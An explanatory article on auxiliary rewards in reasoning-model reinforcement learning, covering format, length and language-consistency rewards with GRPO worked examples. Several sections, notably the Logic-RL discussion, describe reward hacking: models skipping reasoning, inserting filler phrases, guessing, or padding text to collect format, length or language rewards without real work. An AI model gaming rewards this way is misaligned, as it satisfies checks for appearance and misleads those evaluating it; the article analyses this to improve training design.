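# Quality-of-life rewards in reasoning-model training: format, language, repetition and refusal

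## How a reasoning model is trained on several rewards at once

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the score depends on whether the answer is correct. But a correct answer can come in text that switches languages partway through, repeats itself or lacks a layout that a user or another program could rely on, so developers add smaller rewards and penalties for format, language, repetition, length and refusal. "Quality-of-life rewards" is an informal label for these, and papers use the terms "auxiliary rewards" or "reward shaping".

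### From prompt to update

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. For each training prompt, the policy samples several complete outputs, called rollouts. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model marks its final answer with the typesetting notation for a box. A few lines of code extract the number and compare it with 77, the correct sum, and the rollout earns 1 if they match and 0 if not. For a programming task, a checker runs the model's code against test cases. This score is the accuracy reward, and training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

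How the scores change the model depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common choice, and the one that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. GRPO grades on a curve. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and computes an advantage, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the model, defines as

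A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, m the mean reward of its group and s the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for the question about primes and two of them end in 77. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

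The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the two correct rollouts and lowers it in the six wrong ones, by an amount that depends on the advantage. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy by clipping the ratio between a rollout's new and old probability and adding a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 such steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

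When accuracy is the only reward and all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes several projects that discard such groups. Adding a second reward can make the advantages nonzero, because rollouts that tie on accuracy can still differ in format or length.

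The reward is also a single number for a whole rollout, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the difficulty of credit assignment (working out which part of an output deserves the reward) to this sparsity. GRPO does not address the problem and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a correct rollout lapses into another language for two paragraphs, the update reinforces those paragraphs along with the rest.

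### What a correct answer leaves out

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model, which had been trained mostly on text in those two languages. The accuracy check scored only the final answer, so a mixed-language chain of thought that reached the right answer received the same accuracy reward as a readable one in a single language.

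R1-Zero was trained with a format reward as well as a correctness reward. The introduction of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as based solely on correctness, but the section on reward design adds a second reward, of equal weight, for placing the reasoning between a pair of tags. This format reward applied to the structure of the output and did not constrain the text inside the tags.

R1-Zero also had less conspicuous shortcomings. After reasoning, it gave only the answer, with no explanation for the user. On IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, it scored 46.6, compared with 83.3 for the finished DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek reused R1-Zero's outputs as training data, it filtered out repetitive and mixed-language text, which suggests that repetition was common enough to be worth filtering. Even the finished R1 sometimes reasoned too long about simple questions.

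One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. DeepSeek collected thousands of readable examples and fine-tuned the base model on them before reinforcement learning. The resulting intermediate model reached 71.7 on IF-Eval but only 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes this loss to the small size of the example set. Reinforcement learning can also undo what the model learned from the examples if nothing in the reward protects it. The other remedy is therefore to put the missing qualities into the reward itself.

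### The auxiliary terms

An auxiliary term is any reward or penalty that developers add to the accuracy reward. A format term checks for a required layout, such as reasoning between tags followed by exactly one boxed answer. A language term measures how much of the text is in the intended language; DeepSeek-R1's is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in that language. A repetition term subtracts points when the same n-gram (a run of n consecutive words or tokens) recurs too often. A length term usually penalises output that exceeds a limit or the group's average length, though some developers reward longer reasoning instead. In a refusal, the model declines to answer because it treats the request as unsafe or cannot answer it. A refusal term rewards appropriate refusals and penalises needless ones.

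Format rewards are by far the most common of these. In Zhang and colleagues' table of fifteen DeepSeek-R1 replications, eight combined an accuracy reward with a format reward, two combined it with a length reward, and five used accuracy alone. The table lists no language, repetition or refusal rewards.

Part of the reason may be that some reward terms are easier to compute than others. A few lines of code can check tags, count words and find repeated n-grams. Refusal is harder to score because it requires judging whether the prompt deserved an answer. For safety, DeepSeek trained a separate reward model, a neural network that outputs a score, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

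### Adding a term or gating it

The simplest way to combine an auxiliary reward with the accuracy reward is to add the two. DeepSeek weighted accuracy and format equally when training R1-Zero. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) weights accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1, on the grounds that following a format is easier to learn than answering correctly.

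The alternative is a gate, a condition that must hold before another reward counts. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a training recipe for models that reason over images and text, the weights are again 0.9 and 0.1, but a correct answer earns nothing for accuracy unless the format is fully valid. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite arrangement, in which a task's primary reward, such as correctness, gates the auxiliary ones. A rollout that fails the task cannot score higher on an auxiliary reward than it did on the task, so a wrong answer in mathematics gets zero for both.

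The choice changes which rollouts come out ahead. The last two columns use weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rollout | Sum, equal weights | Sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | Accuracy counts only if format is valid | Format counts only if answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, valid format | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, invalid format | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, valid format | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, invalid format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

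Another group of eight rollouts might contain two that are correct but lack the required tags, two that are wrong but tagged, and four that are neither correct nor tagged. Under the equal-weight sum, the first four each earn 1 and the rest 0, so the first four each have an advantage of +1. GRPO then pushes the policy equally towards the correct answers and the tagged wrong ones. With weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, the correct rollouts have an advantage of about +1.72 and the tagged wrong ones about −0.40, which is closer to what a developer would want. If format gates accuracy, so that a correct answer is rewarded only when it is tagged, the correct but untagged rollouts earn nothing and the tagged wrong ones earn 0.1. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that small reward gives the wrong answers an advantage of +1.73. With such a gate, the policy learns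 layout first and correctness afterwards. That may be tolerable if the first phase is short, and Zhang and colleagues cite one project in which the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 steps.

A more lasting weakness of adding rewards is that a rollout can collect the auxiliary reward without solving the problem. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness for length penalties in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. If the reward is R − λℓ, where R is the task reward, ℓ the length and λ the strength of the penalty, the policy can raise its score by writing less even if its answers are wrong. In their experiments, the added penalty lowered task reward at every strength they tried. They propose instead multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the rollout grows longer than its group's average. A wrong answer then earns zero at any length, and when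 scores are partial, a rollout with a lower task reward gains less from being short.

Gating the auxiliary term on correctness closes that shortcut, but the term can still determine how the correct rollouts rank against each other. When every rollout in a group is correct, it determines the whole ranking. In the last 20 training steps of one run by Leng and colleagues, such groups made up 16% of the mathematics groups that entered the update.

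Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this effect can be large. One method they compared penalises length only when the answer is correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model trained with the stronger setting of this method used 1,265 tokens on average and scored 60.5, while the model trained with plain GRPO used 5,788 tokens and scored 87.2. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, both scored about 41. This pattern is consistent with the effect, because easy problems are the most likely to produce groups of correct rollouts that differ only in length. However, the researchers had a rival method to promote, and other features of the penalty may have contributed.

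Removing gated rewards altogether does not work for every task either. Leng and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward on every task and a gated quality reward on writing. Without these rewards, the model scored 7.9 points higher on mathematics but 5.3 points lower on writing.

### Why a checkable rule is still a proxy

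A loophole is a way to earn a reward, or escape a penalty, without the behaviour the developer wanted. Exploiting one is called reward hacking, and it can happen without the model planning it. The policy samples many varied responses, some score well for the wrong reason, and the update makes those more frequent.

DeepSeek trained a reward model to predict which responses people find helpful. During training, the score from that model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, and it used fixed rules instead of neural reward models for reasoning tasks.

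Fixed rules are safer for accuracy checks than for auxiliary rewards. Lambert describes models as robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code, which is reasonable for accuracy checks because the program tests for almost exactly what the developer wants. If the correct answer is 77, the program looks for 77, though a rollout can still reach it by faulty reasoning. Auxiliary rewards match the developer's goal much less closely. For example, developers want reasoning that a reader can find and follow, but a format reward checks only for tags, the part of this that a program can detect.

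*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses a length reward to encourage sufficiently detailed reasoning before the model calls an outside tool. The reward rises linearly with the number of words in the reasoning section, up to a maximum of 1 at 512 words. It is verifiable because a program can count words without error, but the word count doesn't measure whether the reasoning is detailed. A tight argument of 200 words earns about 0.39, while 512 words of padding earn the full 1.

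Before training, the length of a reasoning section may well correlate with the goal of thorough reasoning, since longer sections in ordinary model output probably contain more detail. Reinforcement learning can weaken that correlation because it searches for whatever increases length, and padding is easier to produce than thought. Developers sometimes anticipate such shortcuts. The format reward in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, to stop the model from writing almost nothing before its answer. Any 100 characters satisfy this rule, so it prevents empty sections but not padding.

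Each auxiliary term that developers have tried raises three questions: what loophole the policy exploited or the developers found first, how they weighted the term against accuracy and whether they added or gated it, and how much it reduced task performance. The last is the hardest to answer because it takes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest. Zhang and colleagues could find no rigorous ablation showing a benefit from the format reward, the most common auxiliary term in their table.

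## Format rewards that models satisfied without reasoning

A format reward can check that a reasoning section exists, but not that it contains any reasoning. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that exploited this gap. They trained the seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, checked its outputs for reward hacking and tightened the format rule as they found it.

### The puzzles and the reward

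The puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generates each puzzle together with its unique solution, so the model's answer is easy to check once it has been found in the output.

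Xie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. Their algorithm, a modified REINFORCE++, did better than GRPO in their tests. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between thinking tags and then state each character's identity between answer tags.

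The reward was the sum of a format score and an answer score. The format score was +1 for a valid format and −1 for an invalid one. The answer score was +2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. A response in a valid format therefore scored 3 if its answer was fully correct and −0.5 if it was wrong.

The paper is less clear about how it scores a correct answer in an invalid format. It says the program checks the answer after validating the format, which suggests that badly formatted answers are never checked. If unchecked answers count as missing, every badly formatted output scores −3, whether or not the answer is right. If the program instead checks every answer and adds the two scores, a correct answer in an invalid format scores +1. Either way, a policy that cannot yet solve the puzzles gains at least two points by fixing its format,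 so training strongly favors the simplest text that passes the format check.

### Seven behaviours and the rules against them

Xie and colleagues consistently saw reward hacking under the early version of the format rule, and they list seven examples. They also give three examples of how they tightened the rule, but don't match each change to a behaviour. The table pairs behaviours with changes that would plausibly have helped.

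| What the policy did | Rule change that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Skipped the reasoning section and answered directly | Each tag must appear exactly once, in the right order |
| Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | The conclusion must be extractable and readable |
| Guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning | The reasoning section must contain genuine reasoning |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | The conclusion must be extractable and readable |
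| Arranged a correct answer so that the program could not extract it | The conclusion must be extractable and readable |
| Went back to reasoning after giving an answer | Each tag must appear exactly once, in the right order |
| Repeated the question, or wrote a phrase such as "thinking process here" | The reasoning section must contain genuine reasoning |

The filler phrase in the last row probably came from the prompt, which showed the layout with the words "reasoning process here" between the thinking tags. A policy could fill the section by copying those words. Guessing also sometimes worked on the easier puzzles. Three characters allow only eight combinations of knight and knave, so a blind guess is right one time in eight, compared with one in 128 for seven characters.

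Some behaviors on the list are not hacks. A policy that solves the puzzle but writes the answer in an unreadable form loses reward, so it isn't exploiting the reward. According to Xie and colleagues, a policy goes back to reasoning after giving an answer because it didn't reason enough beforehand, which is also closer to a mistake than a shortcut.

A simple text pattern can count tags and check their order. Testing for genuine reasoning is much harder, and the paper does not explain how the program does it. A pattern could reject known filler phrases or a copied question, but it could not distinguish a sound deduction from plausible-looking text. Xie and colleagues call the final reward "nearly unhackable", but the evidence supports only the claim that they closed the loopholes they had noticed. The accuracy reward probably did much to discourage the empty reasoning that the format check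 missed, since a policy cannot reliably solve a seven-person puzzle by filling the reasoning section with nonsense.

They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening thinking tag, so that the model starts inside the reasoning section. *SortedRL* (2026), a later paper on faster training, uses the same puzzles and prompt with the tag already in place. The added tag makes the format easier to follow, but a policy can still close the section immediately.

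The trained model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 0.19 to 0.89, compared with 0.81 for DeepSeek-R1. On puzzles with eight characters, which it had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 0.01 to 0.67. But Xie and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the format reward, so these gains can't be credited to that reward. They state that naive training would lead to "collapsed solutions" but give no figures for such a run.

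The strict format also narrowed their choice of model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, kept writing Python code blocks that broke the format. Removing the system prompt and penalising certain text styles did not fully solve the problem, so they trained a different model.

### Rewarding format alone

Logic-RL always rewarded correct answers as well as format. A small open experiment separated the two by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on each reward alone and then on both. Each run used GRPO on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Evaluations used 50 problems and took place every 20 steps. The prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final answer in tags.

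| Reward | Format compliance, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 to 1.000 | 0.228 to 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 to 0.062 | 0.258 to 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy, 0.3 format | 0.390 to 0.838 | 0.258 to 0.325 |

The accuracy column counts an output as correct if its last number matches the solution, whether or not it is in tags. Training on format alone produced perfect formatting, but the model answered far fewer questions correctly. Training on accuracy alone raised accuracy and made formatting worse, although that run used a more lenient reward that accepted the correct number anywhere in the output. Training on the weighted sum improved both, and its final accuracy was only one point below that of the accuracy-only run.

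The experimenter argues that accuracy collapsed because once nearly every rollout has a valid format, the advantages vanish and nothing protects accuracy. That can explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell, since it had already dropped to 0.060 by step 20, when format compliance was still rising towards its maximum. More likely, the early updates favoured whatever text produced the tags most dependably, whether or not it solved the problem. The prompt contained a sample answer, 42, in the required tags, and an output that copied it would presumably have passed.

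The experiment used one random seed and a very small model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the fall from 0.228 to 0.025 persisted over five successive evaluations, which makes it harder to attribute to chance.

### When format alone raises accuracy

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy rose, even though they also trained without checking whether answers were correct. Their format reward was 1 if the output contained a boxed answer that a mathematics library accepted as valid notation, and 0 otherwise, including when the box was empty. Any well-formed number received the full reward, even if it was wrong.

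They trained several models with GRPO, mainly on 17,000 mathematics problems, and compared this reward with an ordinary accuracy reward. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another high-school competition.

| Starting model | Untrained | Accuracy reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
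| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points when trained with the format reward alone, 91% of the 16.4 points it gained with the accuracy reward. The share was 59% for the Llama model and 44% for Mathstral, so the result depends heavily on the starting model. Xin and colleagues expect limited gains where the base model is weak.

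During the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total gain, the format-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B tracked the accuracy-reward run closely. The format-only run then barely improved through step 100.

Base models have only learned to continue text, and this one often failed to finish cleanly before training. Its outputs were highly repetitive, including boxes stacked one after another, but most of this repetition disappeared within 15 training steps. Even before training, the model could solve 63.3% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, though only 16.7% in a single attempt. Xin and colleagues conclude that training mostly brought out knowledge the model already had.

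Test problems in Qwen's training data could have produced the same pattern, so Xin and colleagues also tested the 7B model on three benchmarks they consider free of such contamination. Its average score on them rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format reward and to 16.3 with the accuracy reward.

To get past the plateau, they added a length reward. With x as the output's length divided by the maximum allowed, and p as the preferred fraction, it is

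R = 1 − (1 − x/p)² for x up to p

R = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² for x above p

With p set to 0.5, an output half the maximum length earns 1, an empty one earns 0 and one at the maximum length earns −1. An output with an invalid format cannot score above 0, whatever its length.

The combined reward reached 56.8 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.8 points more than the accuracy reward did. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and two more correct answers there account for 2.2 of those points. The paper's headline AIME score of 40.0%, or 12 of the 30 problems, came from training on a different problem set. The results are good evidence that format and length can substitute for much of the accuracy reward on these models, but weak evidence that they work better.

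Several differences could explain why format-only training helped this model and ruined the small one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is larger and specialises in mathematics. It already satisfied the format rule 87.3% of the time on MATH-500, so it needed to change little, while the small model started at 43.8%. The two experiments also measured accuracy differently. Xin and colleagues' scoring relied on extracting a clearly presented answer, so better formatting could raise the score by itself. The small-model experiment scored the last number, with or without tags, so better formatting could not raise the score in this way.

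### Worse reasoning or an answer the checker missed

A model's measured accuracy can fall because it reasons worse, or because it writes correct answers where the checker does not find them. Likewise, accuracy can rise because the model reasons better or because the checker finds more of its answers. If the checker counts every unreadable answer as wrong, then

measured accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

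Xin and colleagues report both format accuracy and answer accuracy on MATH-500, so we can roughly separate the effect of better formatting from that of more correct answers. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a valid format in 87.3% of outputs and a measured accuracy of 61.7%, which implies that about 70.7% of its readable answers were correct. After format-only training, 96.3% of outputs had a valid format and measured accuracy was 70.1%, or about 72.8% among readable answers. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed at 70.7%, better formatting alone would have raised measured accuracy to 68.1%, which is 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained.

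The same calculation for the accuracy reward attributes 5.4 of 12.3 points to formatting. It assumes that newly readable answers are correct as often as the others, which probably overstates the contribution of formatting, because outputs that continue past the answer may come from harder problems. Even so, it suggests that both rewards improved formatting by a similar amount and that the accuracy reward improved the answers themselves considerably more.

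The small open experiment measured how much results depend on the extractor, the code that finds the final answer in an output. It compared three extractors on 500 outputs, with a language model judging which answer each output actually gave. The judge's labels had matched human labels on 48 of 50 outputs. Based on the judge's labels, 140 of the 500 answers were correct.

| Extractor | Correct answers it credited, of 140 | Wrong answers it credited, of 360 | F1 score |
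|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere in the output | 135 | 57 | 0.813 |
| Last number in the output | 128 | 5 | 0.938 |
| Number inside the answer tags | 44 | 2 | 0.473 |

The F1 score combines how many correct answers an extractor finds with how rarely it credits wrong ones. The extractor that accepted the right number anywhere in a response gave false rewards, because the number could appear in an intermediate calculation when the final answer was different. Almost 30% of the answers it credited were wrong. The extractor that required tags missed more than two-thirds of the correct answers.

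When the experimenter trained on the tag-based extractor, the reward nearly tripled, from 0.100 to 0.270, but accuracy measured by the last number in each response rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. Format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890 over the same run. If the reward had risen only in proportion to compliance, it would have reached 0.213, which is about two-thirds of the gain.

By contrast, the drop in accuracy to 0.025 under the format-only reward is probably a real loss of ability, unless training also changed how the model ended its outputs. Accuracy there was measured by taking the last number in each output as the answer, a method that does not depend on tags and found 91% of correct answers in the comparison above.

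In the experiment, the last-number extractor was the most faithful but produced the worst model when used as the reward. When the trained models always chose their most probable next token, the judge marked 16 of 50 answers correct for the model trained on the last number, compared with 23 for the untrained model, 23 for the model trained to put the number anywhere and 24 for the model trained on tags. The last-number model's additional errors were mostly in arithmetic rather than formatting.

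This result is fragile because it rests on a seven-problem difference in one run, and the ranking changed when the models sampled their answers. The last-number model then scored 0.325, compared with 0.343 for the best model and 0.282 for the worst. The result does show that a reward can measure an untrained model's outputs accurately and still be a poor training reward, because training changes the outputs.

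Rule-based checks also often miss correct answers outside such small tests. Zhang and colleagues describe how Bespoke Labs filtered DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions to build a training set. A rule-based check kept 25% of the examples, and the language-model judge that replaced it kept 73%. The judge may have accepted some wrong answers, but the 48-point gap suggests that the rules rejected many correct ones. If used as a reward, the rule-based check would have penalised correct reasoning because of how the answer was written.

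### Whether the format reward is needed

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the format reward. It trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate expected reward. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Format still mattered, because the program looked for the answer only between the answer tags, and a correct answer anywhere else earned 0. Correct formatting earned nothing by itself, so the model had no incentive to produce well-formatted wrong answers. But the reward didn't check the content of the reasoning section, so an output with a placeholder there and a correct answer would earn the full reward. Such outputs prevail only if the policy can solve the problems without reasoning, and on hard problems it usually can't.

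The policy learned the format quickly anyway. Hu and colleagues found that their prompt alone, which described the tags and ended with the opening thinking tag, made the base model very likely to format its responses correctly. Training on correct answers then reinforced the format.

Hu and colleagues' 32B model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, 92.2 on MATH-500 and 55.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base scored 47.0, 91.6 and 55.0. A strong model can therefore be trained without a separate format reward, but the comparison can't establish whether removing the reward helped, because the algorithm and the data also differed. Hu and colleagues call the minimal reward optimal, with "no room for potential reward hacking". They cite preliminary experiments but report no controlled comparison with a format reward.

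In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from several families on about 8,000 mathematics problems each. They normally gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For two of the models, they also tried a strict version that gave −1 to any output without its final answer in a box.

Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the strict rule. Its outputs grew rapidly longer early in training, but its accuracy did not improve. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start and held up longer, but later its accuracy fell and its chains of thought became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues plot these results but give no final scores for the strict runs. Under the plain accuracy reward, the average score across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3 to 55.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

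They attribute the damage to lost exploration, since the penalty discourages attempts the policy could have learned from. Like a format gate, the penalty can also push an update away from correct answers. If all the correct rollouts in a group are unboxed and a few wrong ones are boxed, the strict rule gives the boxed ones 0 and the rest −1, so GRPO favours the boxed wrong answers. A weak base model that rarely uses boxes will produce many such groups.

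The finding applies to a severe penalty, and a small bonus for good formatting might do no harm. It is also hard to reconcile with Logic-RL, which used a penalty at least as severe and whose model kept improving. Starting from an instruction-tuned model may have helped, but Logic-RL also tested the corresponding base model and found nearly identical training curves. Zeng and colleagues point out that Qwen base models already follow instructions fairly well, which may explain why Logic-RL avoided the early collapse seen with Llama. It does not explain why Qwen-2.5-7B later deteriorated in the other project but not in Logic-RL. The two projects also used different tasks, algorithms and format rules.

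Many developers have kept the format reward. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a valid format alongside its accuracy reward, and *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) still checks both tags and correctness on the knights-and-knaves puzzles. The French company Mistral made a valid format a condition for any further reward when training its Magistral models.

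Developers could instead teach the format by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, but this can lower the model's final performance. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general set of example conversations for varying numbers of steps, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The final average score was 49.6 without fine-tuning, 44.6 with 20 steps of fine-tuning, and 34.0 with 4,000 steps.

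Xin and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions. Its format accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.7%, but its answer accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 61.7% to 51.3%. Fine-tuning the model on its own well-formatted outputs, newly generated during training, raised answer accuracy to 71.3%, compared with 70.1% from reinforcement learning on format alone.

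## The language consistency reward in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese despite its format reward, so DeepSeek added a reward to DeepSeek-R1's training for the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The reward kept the language stable, but performance fell slightly, according to DeepSeek. Other researchers have since measured drops ranging from almost zero to 18 percentage points, depending largely on how well the model reasons in the language it has to use.

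### Why languages mix when only the answer counts

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows two rollouts for a Korean word problem about the ages of two brothers. One reasons in Korean and the other in English, but both reach the correct answer, 32, and earn the full accuracy reward.

This is harmful mainly because most models have seen far more English than Korean, and so usually solve problems more often in English. Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for a Korean question. Six are in Korean, and two of those are correct. The other two are in English, and both are correct. Four rollouts are right and four are wrong, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to −2 for the Korean rollouts and +2 for the English ones, so the update favors English even though the reward doesn't depend on language. The next batch then has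 more English rollouts, and the drift continues.

To study this drift, the researchers had GPT-4o translate GSM8K into five languages and trained three small models on each translation with GRPO. On the Ukrainian problems, Llama-3.2-3B switched to English between about steps 100 and 250. The share of Ukrainian words in its test responses fell from more than 80% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. The table gives the share of words in the language of the problems after training.

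| Language of the problems | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 2.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 14.3% | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 1.4% | 84.1% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

OLMo, which was trained mostly on English text, stopped using all five languages. Llama and Qwen kept using Chinese and Japanese, which are common in training data, but Llama stopped using Ukrainian and kept Thai, while Qwen stopped using Thai and kept Ukrainian. Qwen gained 31.7 points on the Thai problems, where it switched to English, and only 4.9 on the Ukrainian problems, where it did not.

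Models switch to English more when the problems are harder. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers mixed in harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The switch to English doesn't explain the whole gain, since the model also learns more mathematics from harder problems. But supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same problems, which kept 94.5% of the words on that test in Korean, raised accuracy to only 30.9%.

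A test on a larger OLMo model, with seven billion parameters, suggests that such gains come mainly from the model applying to Chinese questions an ability it already had in English. Before training on Chinese problems, it solved 46.4% of the test problems in both languages and another 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English, and it reasoned about the Chinese versions almost entirely in English.

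These models mostly replaced one language with another, whereas R1-Zero mixed two in the same response. GRPO can reinforce mixing too, because it rewards every part of a correct rollout equally. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked English-Chinese mixing across stages of model development and identified reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the key trigger. It also found that mixing correlates with question difficulty.

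Some mixing, however, starts before reinforcement learning. According to *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 59% of a set of Thai questions in Chinese before any further training, when given no instruction about which language to use. After three passes through the data, reinforcement learning on accuracy and format had moved it to English for 99.7% of the questions, which made its language consistent but no easier for a Thai reader to understand.

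### What the reward counts and what it misses

*DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as

R_language = (target-language words in the chain of thought) / (all words in the chain of thought)

The language consistency reward ranges from 0 to 1. DeepSeek added it to the rest of the reward without a coefficient, on both reasoning and general prompts.

Take an English prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and this chain of thought:

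The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. 它们的和是 77. So the answer is 77.

The Chinese clause means "their sum is 77". Leaving out the numbers, the trace contains nine English words and four Chinese ones, so the reward is 9/13, or about 0.69. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a program might instead count each of the five characters as a word, which would give 9/14, or 0.64. Counting the eleven numbers as English words would give 20/24, or 0.83. The formula does not specify which method to use. In the experiments on translated GSM8K, the program deleted mathematical notation and sorted the remaining words by script, which can distinguish Ukrainian from English but not French from English.

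If a correct answer earns 1 and the format reward is ignored, the example trace receives a total reward of 1.69. The same reasoning would receive 2 if it were entirely in English and 1 if it were entirely in Chinese. A wrong answer reasoned entirely in English would also receive 1, because the language reward has no coefficient to scale it down and can add as much as a correct answer.

GRPO can further strengthen the effect of the language consistency reward. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group are correct, seven are entirely in English, and 2% of the words in the eighth are Chinese. The rewards differ by only 0.02, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the mixed rollout an advantage of −2.65. A single wrong answer among seven correct ones would receive the same advantage under an accuracy reward, so the update discourages a few Chinese words as strongly as it would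 discourage a mistake.

The ratio also doesn't account for length. A chain of thought with one English word scores 1, the same as a complete proof in English. An empty one has no defined score because the formula would divide zero by zero. A trace with 90 English and 10 Chinese words scores 0.90. The policy can raise this to 1 by translating the ten words, as DeepSeek would want, or by deleting them along with any reasoning they contained. It can also keep the Chinese and add 100 words of English filler to score 0.95.

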